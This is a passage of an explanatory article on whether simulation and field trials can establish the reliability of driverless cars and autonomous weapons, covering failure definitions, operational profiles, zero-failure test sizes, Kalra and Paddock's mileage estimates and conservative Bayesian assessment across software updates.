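# Can simulation and field trials validate the reliability of autonomous systems?

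## What a claim of reliability says

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control. Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads, and armed forces are developing weapons that can select and attack targets once someone has switched them on. People who build, buy or license such machines want to know how often they will fail. The usual term for this is reliability, the probability that a system does its task without a defined failure, for a stated amount of use under stated conditions.

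Engineers often work with the failure rate instead, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as miles, hours or engagements. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the reliability over an exposure t is e^(−λt). A car that averages one failure per million miles therefore has a 99% chance of covering 10,000 miles without a failure, and a 37% chance of covering a million.

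### What "safer than a human driver" leaves out

The claim that a vehicle is "safer than a human driver" omits almost all the details needed to test it. Regulators have adopted a similar standard. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

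A claim that a fleet is "safer" doesn't define what counts as a failure. It could refer to deaths, injuries, collisions of any kind or traffic violations, and a fleet may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason will seldom hit anything but may well be hit by other cars.

Even a clear definition leaves room for judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a software monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. Allowing a dangerous manoeuvre is a false negative, and blocking a harmless one is a false positive. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. When it intervenes, the car brakes and nobody sees what would have happened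 otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct that from recorded data, sometimes with a model of how other drivers would have reacted. The count of failures therefore depends partly on a model. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are credible and leave the uncertainty in them out of their calculations.

An error rate also means very little without its unit of exposure. In their worked example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false positives and two false negatives, or 8 errors per 100,000 decisions. If the monitor decides ten times a second, 50,000 decisions take 83 minutes, and the same record amounts to almost three errors per hour of driving. For comparison, Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rates that safety-critical systems have to meet at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. The comparison is somewhat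 unfair, since a wrong decision by a monitor does not necessarily cause a crash, and errors in successive decisions would tend to cluster.

The claim also needs an operational profile, which is the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Without one, overall crash rates can mislead, as some invented figures show. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 10 in cities, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 5.5. An automated vehicle has 1.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 11 in cities, but drives 90% of its miles on motorways. Its overall rate is about 2.2, less than half the human rate, even though it crashes more often per mile than human drivers both on motorways and in cities.

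A claim of reliability also depends on which version of the vehicle was tested. Salako and Muhammad tie their count to a single software version as well as to a narrow set of conditions: city streets, daylight, dry weather, junctions with traffic lights, and speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. An update produces a different program, and working out how much of the old record still applies to it is a separate problem. Some systems may even change themselves while in service, so a test result describes them only as they were when tested. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces from then on.

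Finally, the claim needs a threshold and a level of confidence. Somebody has to turn a threshold such as "a competent human driver" into a number, such as the rate of injury crashes among human drivers on the same roads. The claim needs a confidence level because test results depend partly on luck. A monitor with a true error rate of 16 per 100,000 decisions, twice the observed rate, would still make four errors or fewer in 50,000 decisions about one time in ten. The usual remedy is a confidence bound, a limit on the failure rate computed by a method that is right in a stated share of repeated trials. For four errors in 50,000 independent decisions, the 95% upper bound is about 18 per 100,000, more than double the observed rate. The 95% is how often the method is right, not the chance that this particular monitor's error rate lies below the bound. A stricter threshold requires more exposure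 to test, and for rare failures the amount becomes very large.

With all of these details included, the claim might be that version 5.2 of the software has fewer than two injury crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence, when driving in the named districts of one city, by day and in dry weather, on the mix of trips that customers ordered last year. A trial could show this claim to be false.

### Where the system may operate, and what a scenario tests

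The named districts, daylight and dry weather in that sentence are part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Under the draft UN rules, as the law firm Sidley summarises them, a manufacturer has to describe the domain's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The operational profile describes how often different situations occur within the domain. Two taxi fleets can have the same domain but quite different profiles, for instance if one works mostly at school closing time.

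Automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space, is a small, concrete case. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), such a system works in parking areas and at no more than 30 km/h. The Commission also sets out test scenarios, which are short, specified sequences of events. In one scenario, testers place an object in the path of a car that is already driving itself. They do this in up to eight locations, depending on the car park, including behind a curve and within a metre of the top of a downward ramp. The car has to detect the object and stop, then continue once the testers remove it.

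The approval authority sets the criteria for passing, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A pass therefore shows that the car stopped for an object of the declared size in the places tested. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the list of scenarios doesn't include how often hard cases, or objects smaller than the declared one, occur in a real car park.

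### Two ways for a weapon to fail

The claim "This weapon is 98% reliable" needs the same additions, plus a description of the enemy's attempts to make the weapon fail, which carmakers do not usually have to consider. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs weapons able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, defines failure to include any inability of the system to perform as intended. It lists causes ranging from coding errors and human mistakes to jamming and decoys. A weapon fooled by a decoy has therefore failed, even if every part of it worked.

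The directive is chiefly concerned with unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. But the US Department of Defense adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that never fires causes no unintended engagements, but it is useless. Failing to engage a valid target is a different failure from engaging a wrong one, and designers can often reduce one by accepting more of the other.

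Testers of machine learning use two measures for this, recall and precision, and both appear in the glossary of the US Department of Defense's guidebook. For a weapon, recall is the share of valid targets that it engages, and precision is the share of its engagements that are against valid targets. Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets, and it engages 45 of those and 19 of the other 950. It has decided correctly in 97.6% of cases, and its recall is 90%. But its precision is only about 70%, which means that about three in ten of its engagements are against objects it should not have engaged.

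If the same weapon is used where 10 objects in 1,000 are valid targets, it still engages nine in ten of the valid ones and 2% of the rest, which makes 9 right engagements and about 20 wrong ones. More than two-thirds of its strikes are now mistakes, yet its share of correct decisions has risen to 97.9%. Only its operational profile has changed. A single reliability figure would hide this, as would a log that didn't distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad found that, for their driving monitor, such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

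### Checking against the specification and against the need

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it is good enough for its intended use. Validating a finished system requires the most realistic setting that testers can arrange. Simulators need validation too, since a simulator can follow its design exactly and still reproduce real driving conditions poorly.

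Careful testing against a bad requirement does not fix the requirement, so a system can pass verification and still fail validation. In an example from the US Department of Defense's guidebook, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If the engineers write that the arm shall not contact objects, they have forbidden it to touch the tool. If they instead list the objects it must avoid, the arm can pass a test on every item and then knock over something that nobody thought to list. The Department complains more broadly that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test, largely because nobody can know in advance every situation the system will face.

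The new UN rules call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials of driving systems, UN News reported. In a simulator, developers can stage a child running into the road a million times without putting a child at risk, but the result depends on how accurately the sensors, road surface and child are simulated. On a test track the vehicle, its brakes and the weather are real, though the testers still choose the events. Armed forces use ranges in much the same way, with real weapons, stand-in targets and colleagues playing the enemy.

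Of these settings, only trials on public roads present situations roughly as often as they occur in use, and only if the trial routes resemble the later service. Crashes per mile in such a trial can therefore serve directly as an estimate of the crash rate in use. If a car fails 3 of 100 staged emergencies on a track, someone still has to find out how often such emergencies happen before estimating a rate. However, emergencies are so rare on public roads that even a long trial may contain none.

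### Why learned software is harder to test than a bearing

Reliability testing has long had good methods for mechanical parts. A manufacturer can run a hundred copies of a bearing until they wear out, plot the times to failure, and use the physics of load and temperature to predict what happens between the test points. Software does not wear out, and it usually does the same thing when given exactly the same input, so its failures depend on which situations it encounters. Repeating one test a thousand times gives some information about the system's variability but almost none about how it behaves in other situations.

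With learned software, testers also lose much of their ability to reason from one situation to similar ones. Sifakis points out that AI systems learn from data and are not fully defined by design, which in his view changes both what reliability means and what it takes to demonstrate it. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but actually responds to anything in a certain shade of red. It could pass any number of tests with ordinary stop signs. In a made-up log in Salako and Muhammad, a monitor correctly intervenes when an object is 23.1 metres away and the gap is closing at 7.5 metres per second. Moments later, with the object 20.9 metres away and the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second, it wrongly lets the car carry on. A bearing's success under a heavy load is good evidence that it will succeed under a slightly lighter one,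 but the monitor's first success was not good evidence that it would handle a very similar situation.

The contrast is one of degree. Large hand-written programs can also be too complex to analyze, as the Department acknowledges, and bearings sometimes fail because of odd conditions. But roads and battlefields present far too many distinct situations to test one by one, and without a theory of how the software behaves between test points, its behavior in each untested situation remains partly uncertain.

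### From trials to a claim about use

To support a claim about reliability in use, testers define what counts as a failure, run one version of the system for a known amount of exposure, count the failures, and compute a failure rate with a confidence bound. If the test situations occurred in the same proportions as in the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in use, the result estimates the failure rate under the conditions tested. If testers staged or simulated the situations, they must also weight the results by the operational profile and show that the staging or simulator was realistic enough.

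The arithmetic applies only to those conditions. Predicting how the system will perform in service means assuming that service will resemble the tests, with the same software, a similar mix of situations and, for a weapon, an enemy who does nothing new. Users regularly break that assumption, often for good reasons. The US Department of Defense recounts that the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was a weapon for fixed targets such as buildings until its operators worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department also imagines an autonomous ground vehicle that was designed for American roads with full markings but that the military later needs in Britain. The bomb's operators did the adapting, but the vehicle would have to manage driving on the left by itself, and its American test miles would be little evidence of whether it could.

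## How many trials without failure a claim needs

A trial with no failures, the best possible result, puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The limit gets lower as the trial gets longer.

### The rule of three

If failures follow a Poisson process, occurring independently and at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving t miles without one is e^(−rt). To rule out a failure rate of r with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a car with that rate would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives t = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 2.996/r, which statisticians round to 3/r and call the rule of three.

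On American roads in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses that rate as its benchmark for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that they meet it, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by the rate). The distance rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a stricter target of 7.1 failures per billion miles and doubles the resulting distance as a safety margin, which gives 844 million miles.

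If one person dies during the trial, the testers need more miles to make it unlikely that a car with death rate r would have had at most one death. That probability is e^(−rt)(1 + rt), which falls to 5% when rt is 4.74, or 435 million miles. A second death raises the distance to 578 million miles. The US military standard *MIL-STD-690D* uses the same multipliers. For a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, its 95% column lists 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one and 629,375 with two.

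A car that just passes, with one death in 435 million miles, has an observed death rate about a fifth of the human rate. With so little data, the car has to look much better than the benchmark before anyone can conclude that it is no worse.

Testers also have to choose the rule for passing before the trial starts. Suppose they plan for 275 million miles without a death, but a death occurs, and only then do they extend the trial to 435 million miles. This gives the car two chances to pass, so a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

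A zero-failure test would also often fail cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate would drive 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail the test about one time in four.

The increase from 275 to 435 million miles accounts for a death only as one more failure in the count. An assessor might reasonably also see it as a sign that something in the design is wrong. Salako and Muhammad compared four sets of assumptions for assessors who combine test results with cautious prior beliefs. Under one set, no finite amount of failure-free evidence restores the assessor's 95% confidence after a single failure.

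### Counting engagements instead of miles

For tasks that come one at a time, counting trials makes more sense. If a system succeeds in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all n of them with probability Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R), rounded up. The last column of the table uses the binomial distribution to allow for one failure.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
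|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that a weapon is 98% reliable therefore takes 149 engagements in a row without a failure. But testers have to count missed targets and wrong engagements separately. To show that the weapon engages at least 95% of valid targets, they have to present 59 valid targets and see it engage every one. To show that it engages fewer than one in 1,000 of the objects it should leave alone, they have to present 2,995 such objects and see it engage none. The 59 valid targets don't count toward the 2,995.

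Even 2,995 trials without a failure might not be enough. If only 10 in every 1,000 objects are valid targets, and a weapon engages all 10 plus one in 1,000 of the rest, about one in eleven of its strikes will be wrong.

Weapon testers have long used this arithmetic, mostly to find faulty units. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, calculated sample sizes for US nuclear weapons at 90% confidence. In a large stockpile, 45 tests without a failure show 95% reliability. In a stockpile of 100 weapons, 37 are enough, because they make up more than a third of the stockpile. If the testers don't return those 37 to the stockpile, they can claim only a little over 92% reliability for the remaining 63, because all five duds that 95% reliability allows could be among them.

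That reduction in trials does not apply to an autonomous weapon's software. Every copy contains the same program, so a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Testers have to sample the engagements the weapon might face, and there is no fixed number of those.

### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

Kalra and Paddock noted that Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which caused a death. Over the same distance, human drivers would average about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths. The test distance was far too short to show whether the cars were better or worse than people at avoiding injuries or deaths.

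Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published their study in 2016, first as a RAND report and then in a journal with the same mileage figures. They calculated how far cars would have to drive without a failure to bound the failure rate, how far to estimate the rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate. All the results are for 95% confidence, and the driving times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

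| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

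The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the testers have seen. With x failures, the 95% confidence interval extends above and below the estimate by about 1.96/√x of its value. Estimating a death rate to within 20% therefore takes 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate and more if the cars are safer.

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths on average, and autonomous cars that were 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance alone moves such counts by ten or so in either direction. Kalra and Paddock chose this distance so that cars that really were 20% safer would pass the test 80% of the time. With 5 billion miles, they would pass only half the time. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

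Much safer cars need fewer test miles, but Kalra and Paddock's third formula is unreliable for them because it uses an approximation that requires about 30 failures or more. For cars with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives roughly 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that a test allowing at most one death in 435 million miles would pass those cars about 92% of the time.

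Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", at least before releasing the cars to the public. They recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Fleets are now much larger than 100 cars, so they can drive the same required number of miles in fewer years.

The conclusion is strongest for deaths. For injuries and crashes, the requirement in the first row of the table was achievable even in 2016, provided the cars had a perfect record. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, and driverless cars may have a different ratio. They might avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

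### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier, with stricter targets. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a rate some 270 times lower. By the rule of three, showing that takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target isn't absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

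That same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers could expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli then looked at ways to shorten the testing time. Developers might be able to extrapolate from how much a program's reliability improves as they fix faults. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take around 340,000 years.

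The argument for redundancy assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing cannot establish independence. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure.

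Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge should give a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of running for another 1,000. The rule of three gives a similar result, since at 95% confidence the same record supports an average time between failures of only 334 hours.

They also found that debugging has diminishing returns. After 40 failures in the log of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Common faults turn up early and programmers fix them, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

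These results show that testing cannot prove extreme reliability, but it can support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁴, which is a manageable number for a shutdown system if each test takes seconds. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

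In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their earlier work was meant only to show how much evidence each claim requires, and that other writers had misread it as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. By 2011 faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. As a result, they wrote, more of the doubt concerned whether the test set-up and the program that judges each result were trustworthy.

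### What the bound assumes

The rule of three holds only if failures are independent, the system stays the same and the trials resemble real use. A run of trials without failure does little by itself to show when one of these assumptions is false.

Deaths on the road are not quite independent, because one crash can kill several people. Crashes with a shared cause, which engineers call common-mode failures, can distort the calculation more. Suppose a driverless fleet has the same average death rate as human drivers, but its deaths come five at a time, for instance because a bad map sends several cars into the same hazard. The fleet then has only a fifth as many fatal events, so its chance of driving 275 million miles without a death is 55% instead of 5%. Ruling out the human death rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

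Weapon trials can have the same weakness. If testers run 59 engagements over six days, and each day's light and weather determine whether all of that day's engagements succeed, they have only six independent trials. Six trials without failure show a reliability of only 61%, compared with 95% for 59 independent trials.

The assumption of an unchanged system fails because developers keep improving their software. In the journal version of their study, Kalra and Paddock warn that these changes could require even more test miles. The safety engineer Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the study dated and notes that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates earlier experience. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would drive about 420,000 miles in a week. If each weekly version had to be tested from scratch, a week without a death would rule out only death rates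 above about 650 times the human rate. Restarting the count with every update is the strictest possible approach, since many updates change very little, but adding up miles across versions assumes that no update made the system worse.

When a system fails during testing, engineers can check whether its failure rate is changing. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* describes a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours while engineers fixed each cause. Three of the failures came in the first 43 hours and two in the last 700, so the average of one failure per 150 hours probably overstates the final version's failure rate. If there are no failures, testers can't make this check and have to assume the rate is constant.

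Test mileage can be misleading even when the software never changes. After Kalra and Paddock's study came out, a member of a mailing list on system safety observed that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show in a year, with 95% confidence, that they matched the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this was true only if the cars drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

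Suppose a car can cause deaths only in heavy snow, which makes up 1% of its miles in service but 0.1% of its test miles. If it drives 275 million test miles without a death, only 275,000 of them are in heavy snow. Those miles rule out a death rate in heavy snow above about 1.1 per 100,000 miles. That limit would still allow 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles across all driving in service, ten times the human rate. If the test miles include no heavy snow, they place no limit on the death rate in service, however many there are.

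## What earlier evidence adds, and what a software change removes

The rule of three uses only the trial's results and leaves out what engineers learned about the car beforehand, usually by reviewing the design, testing the components and driving the car in simulators and on tracks. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with trial results. An assessor, the person who judges the claim, first writes down how probable each possible failure rate seems. This is the prior distribution. Bayes' theorem then raises the probability of the rates that made the trial's result likely and lowers the others, which gives the posterior distribution.

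### What a prior is worth in miles

The arithmetic is simplest when the prior is an exponential distribution with mean 1/T₀, which gives a failure rate r a probability density proportional to e^(−rT₀). A car with that rate has a probability of e^(−rT) of driving T miles without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the density after those T miles is proportional to the product of the two, e^(−r(T₀ + T)). This is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(T₀ + T), so the prior has the same effect as T₀ additional miles without a failure. The probability that the failure rate is below r is then 1 − e^(−r(T₀ + T)).

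Suppose an assessor expects a new car to cause one death per 100 million miles, slightly fewer than the 1.09 that human drivers cause. T₀ is then 100 million miles, and before the trial the assessor is 66% confident that the car is safer than human drivers. Reaching 95% takes 275 million miles in total, the same as without a prior, but the prior counts for 100 million of them, so the car has to drive 175 million without a death. This 95% is the assessor's own probability that the car's death rate is below the human one, unlike the 95% of a confidence bound.

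To save 100 million miles this way, the assessor needs knowledge as good as 100 million clean miles and has to convince other people of it. The assessor also has to justify the shape of the prior's curve. Suppose an assessor has good reasons to be 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The exponential prior that fits this belief has a T₀ of 21 billion miles and puts the chance that the car is worse than human drivers at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. With that prior, the car needs no road trial. But the assessor never claimed to be that certain. The remaining 10% of doubt might well have included the possibility that the car is worse than human drivers, which the exponential curve, chosen for convenience, almost entirely rules out.

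### The least favourable prior

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of drawing a whole curve. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate, and certain that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

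Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence, after the trial, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody dies in the trial, that prior puts all its probability on two death rates. It puts 90% exactly at the engineering goal, because a trial without deaths is less likely there than at any lower rate. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, where the car is less safe than human drivers but a trial without deaths is still more likely than at any higher rate.

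Bayes' theorem does the rest. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal, p for the human rate and n for the clean miles, the posterior confidence is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

After 69 million miles, a car at the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Weighting these chances by the prior probabilities of 90% and 10% gives 0.893 and 0.047. The first is 95% of the total, so a clean record over 69 million miles means the car has a 95% chance of being at the goal. That distance is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

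An assessor with 10% prior confidence that the goal is met needs 476 million miles, well above the classical figure. At 50% the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure, and at 95% it gives zero. The dispute is therefore now about what prior is justified rather than about road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults, though driverless cars still have a short history. They also hope that a simple safety monitor, which can stop the car when the main software errs, would be easier to verify than the main software.

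With this method, the assessor can also never claim a death rate below the engineering goal, no matter how many miles the car drives without a fatality, because nothing in the stated beliefs supports a lower rate.

A death during the trial changes the least favourable prior. For a stricter claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 186 million miles with no deaths but 3.88 billion with one. With a death, the least favourable prior puts that 90% at the floor, a rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have killed anyone in the trial, so the death is strong evidence for the worse rate that holds the other 10%. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start, would require 1.15 billion miles after one death. Much of the gap between 1.15 and 3.88 billion comes from the floor, which is probably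 the hardest of the assessor's numbers to defend. Raising it to one death in 10¹² miles lowers the assessor's requirement to about 2.2 billion.

### When the log omits the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that is an alarm classifier. A log may record that the monitor failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly (a false positive) or missed a danger (a false negative). Salako and Muhammad extended conservative Bayesian inference to find out how much the missing detail matters.

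Salako and Muhammad's claim concerns the total error rate, which is the probability of a false positive plus that of a false negative. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the total meets a very strict goal of 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions. The assessor also sets a lower limit, either on the total alone or on each type of error separately. The two kinds of limit and two kinds of log give four cases. For each case, Salako and Muhammad prove a theorem that gives the lowest confidence the assessor could be left with.

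If the monitor never fails, all four theorems give the same result, since there is no failure whose type could be missing. Their results differ after a single failure. The table covers a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound. It shows roughly how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

| | Floor under the total only | Floor under each type of error |
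|---|---|---|
| Log omits the type of failure | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| Log records the type of failure | No number is enough | 10 trillion |

About 2,850 cars driving non-stop, each making ten decisions a second, would make 900 billion decisions in a year. After the failure, an assessor with the less detailed log would want less than four more days of driving, while one with the detailed log and a minimum for each type of error would want about 11 years.

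Knowing which kind of error a monitor made can leave an assessor less confident in it than knowing only that it failed. Suppose the failure was a false positive. The assessor has to consider the possibility that a good monitor's rare errors are nearly all false negatives, in which case a false positive is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. If the floor applies only to the total, a good monitor might never produce false positives, and a single one would then rule out the possibility that this monitor is good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can attribute the failure to the kind of error a good monitor does make.

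The assessor with the less detailed log used the worst prior that fitted the stated beliefs, but it was the worst only for the data and model in the calculation. A model that doesn't distinguish the two types of error leaves out the damaging case. To use such logs safely, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two types and keeping the lowest result. Two failures of unknown type, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

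The sizes in the table are worst cases and depend heavily on the floors of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of error. Few assessors would expect a monitor to make only one kind of mistake. Salako and Muhammad also describe their targets as illustrative, and they don't translate errors per decision into crashes. Still, recording the type of each failure takes little effort compared with years of extra driving, and without that record an assessor can't tell how much to lower their confidence.

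Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, makes a similar criticism about driving conditions. A calculation with a single accident rate treats a mile on an empty motorway like a mile in city rain. Popov gives each condition its own accident rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. In some of Popov's invented examples, a trial without accidents raises the predicted accident rate, and the result is higher than conservative inference with a single rate would give. This can happen if the trial shows that hard conditions are more common than the assessor thought. Salako and Muhammad reply that conservative inference would have stayed conservative if the model had included the conditions. That is true, but an assessor has to know which details matter before including them.

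Salako and Muhammad also worked out a case in which the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors could mean that the monitor has stayed in easy conditions.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Strictly speaking, a new software version is a new system with no record. Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise between restarting the mileage count after every update and adding up the miles of all versions. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again finds the least favourable prior, this time a joint prior for the failure rates of both versions.

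In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. The new version then needs the following distances.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt that the new version is no worse than the old adds 19 million miles to the required distance. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the distance the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but stated no such belief about the new one, only that it was probably no worse.

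Beyond a certain point, more clean miles with the old version reduce confidence in the new one. This happens because the assessor has allowed for the possibility that the old version is superb and the new one is not. A very long clean record makes it increasingly probable that the old version is superb, but it is no evidence that the new one is too.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor has to be, say, 90% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and that confidence has to hold however safe the old one turns out to be. The assumption can be reasonable when engineers add an independent safety channel to an existing design, or fix a known weakness and check by analysis that the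 result is safer. It isn't reasonable when the new version is a separate product and the assessor knows only that products of its kind are usually safer.

With this assumption, the old version's miles always help, but only up to a limit. Even an endless clean record for the old version can raise the assessor's starting confidence in the new one only as high as their confidence in the improvement. For Zhao and colleagues' target, if an assessor is 80% confident that each version meets the engineering goal, the new version would have to drive 144 million clean miles without the old record. With an endless clean record for the old version and 90% confidence in the improvement, it would still have to drive 69 million.

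The same reasoning applies when the software stays the same and the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when the share of adverse scenarios drops from 14% to 9%. They take this drop as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, though they don't calculate the 90% from those shares. To support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per scenario, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the conditions have become easier. They leave cases where both the software and the conditions change to future work.

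### When an update makes a car worse

All of these methods require the assessor to be fairly sure that the change did no harm. But updates can introduce new faults, and with learned software nobody can look for them by reading through the changes.

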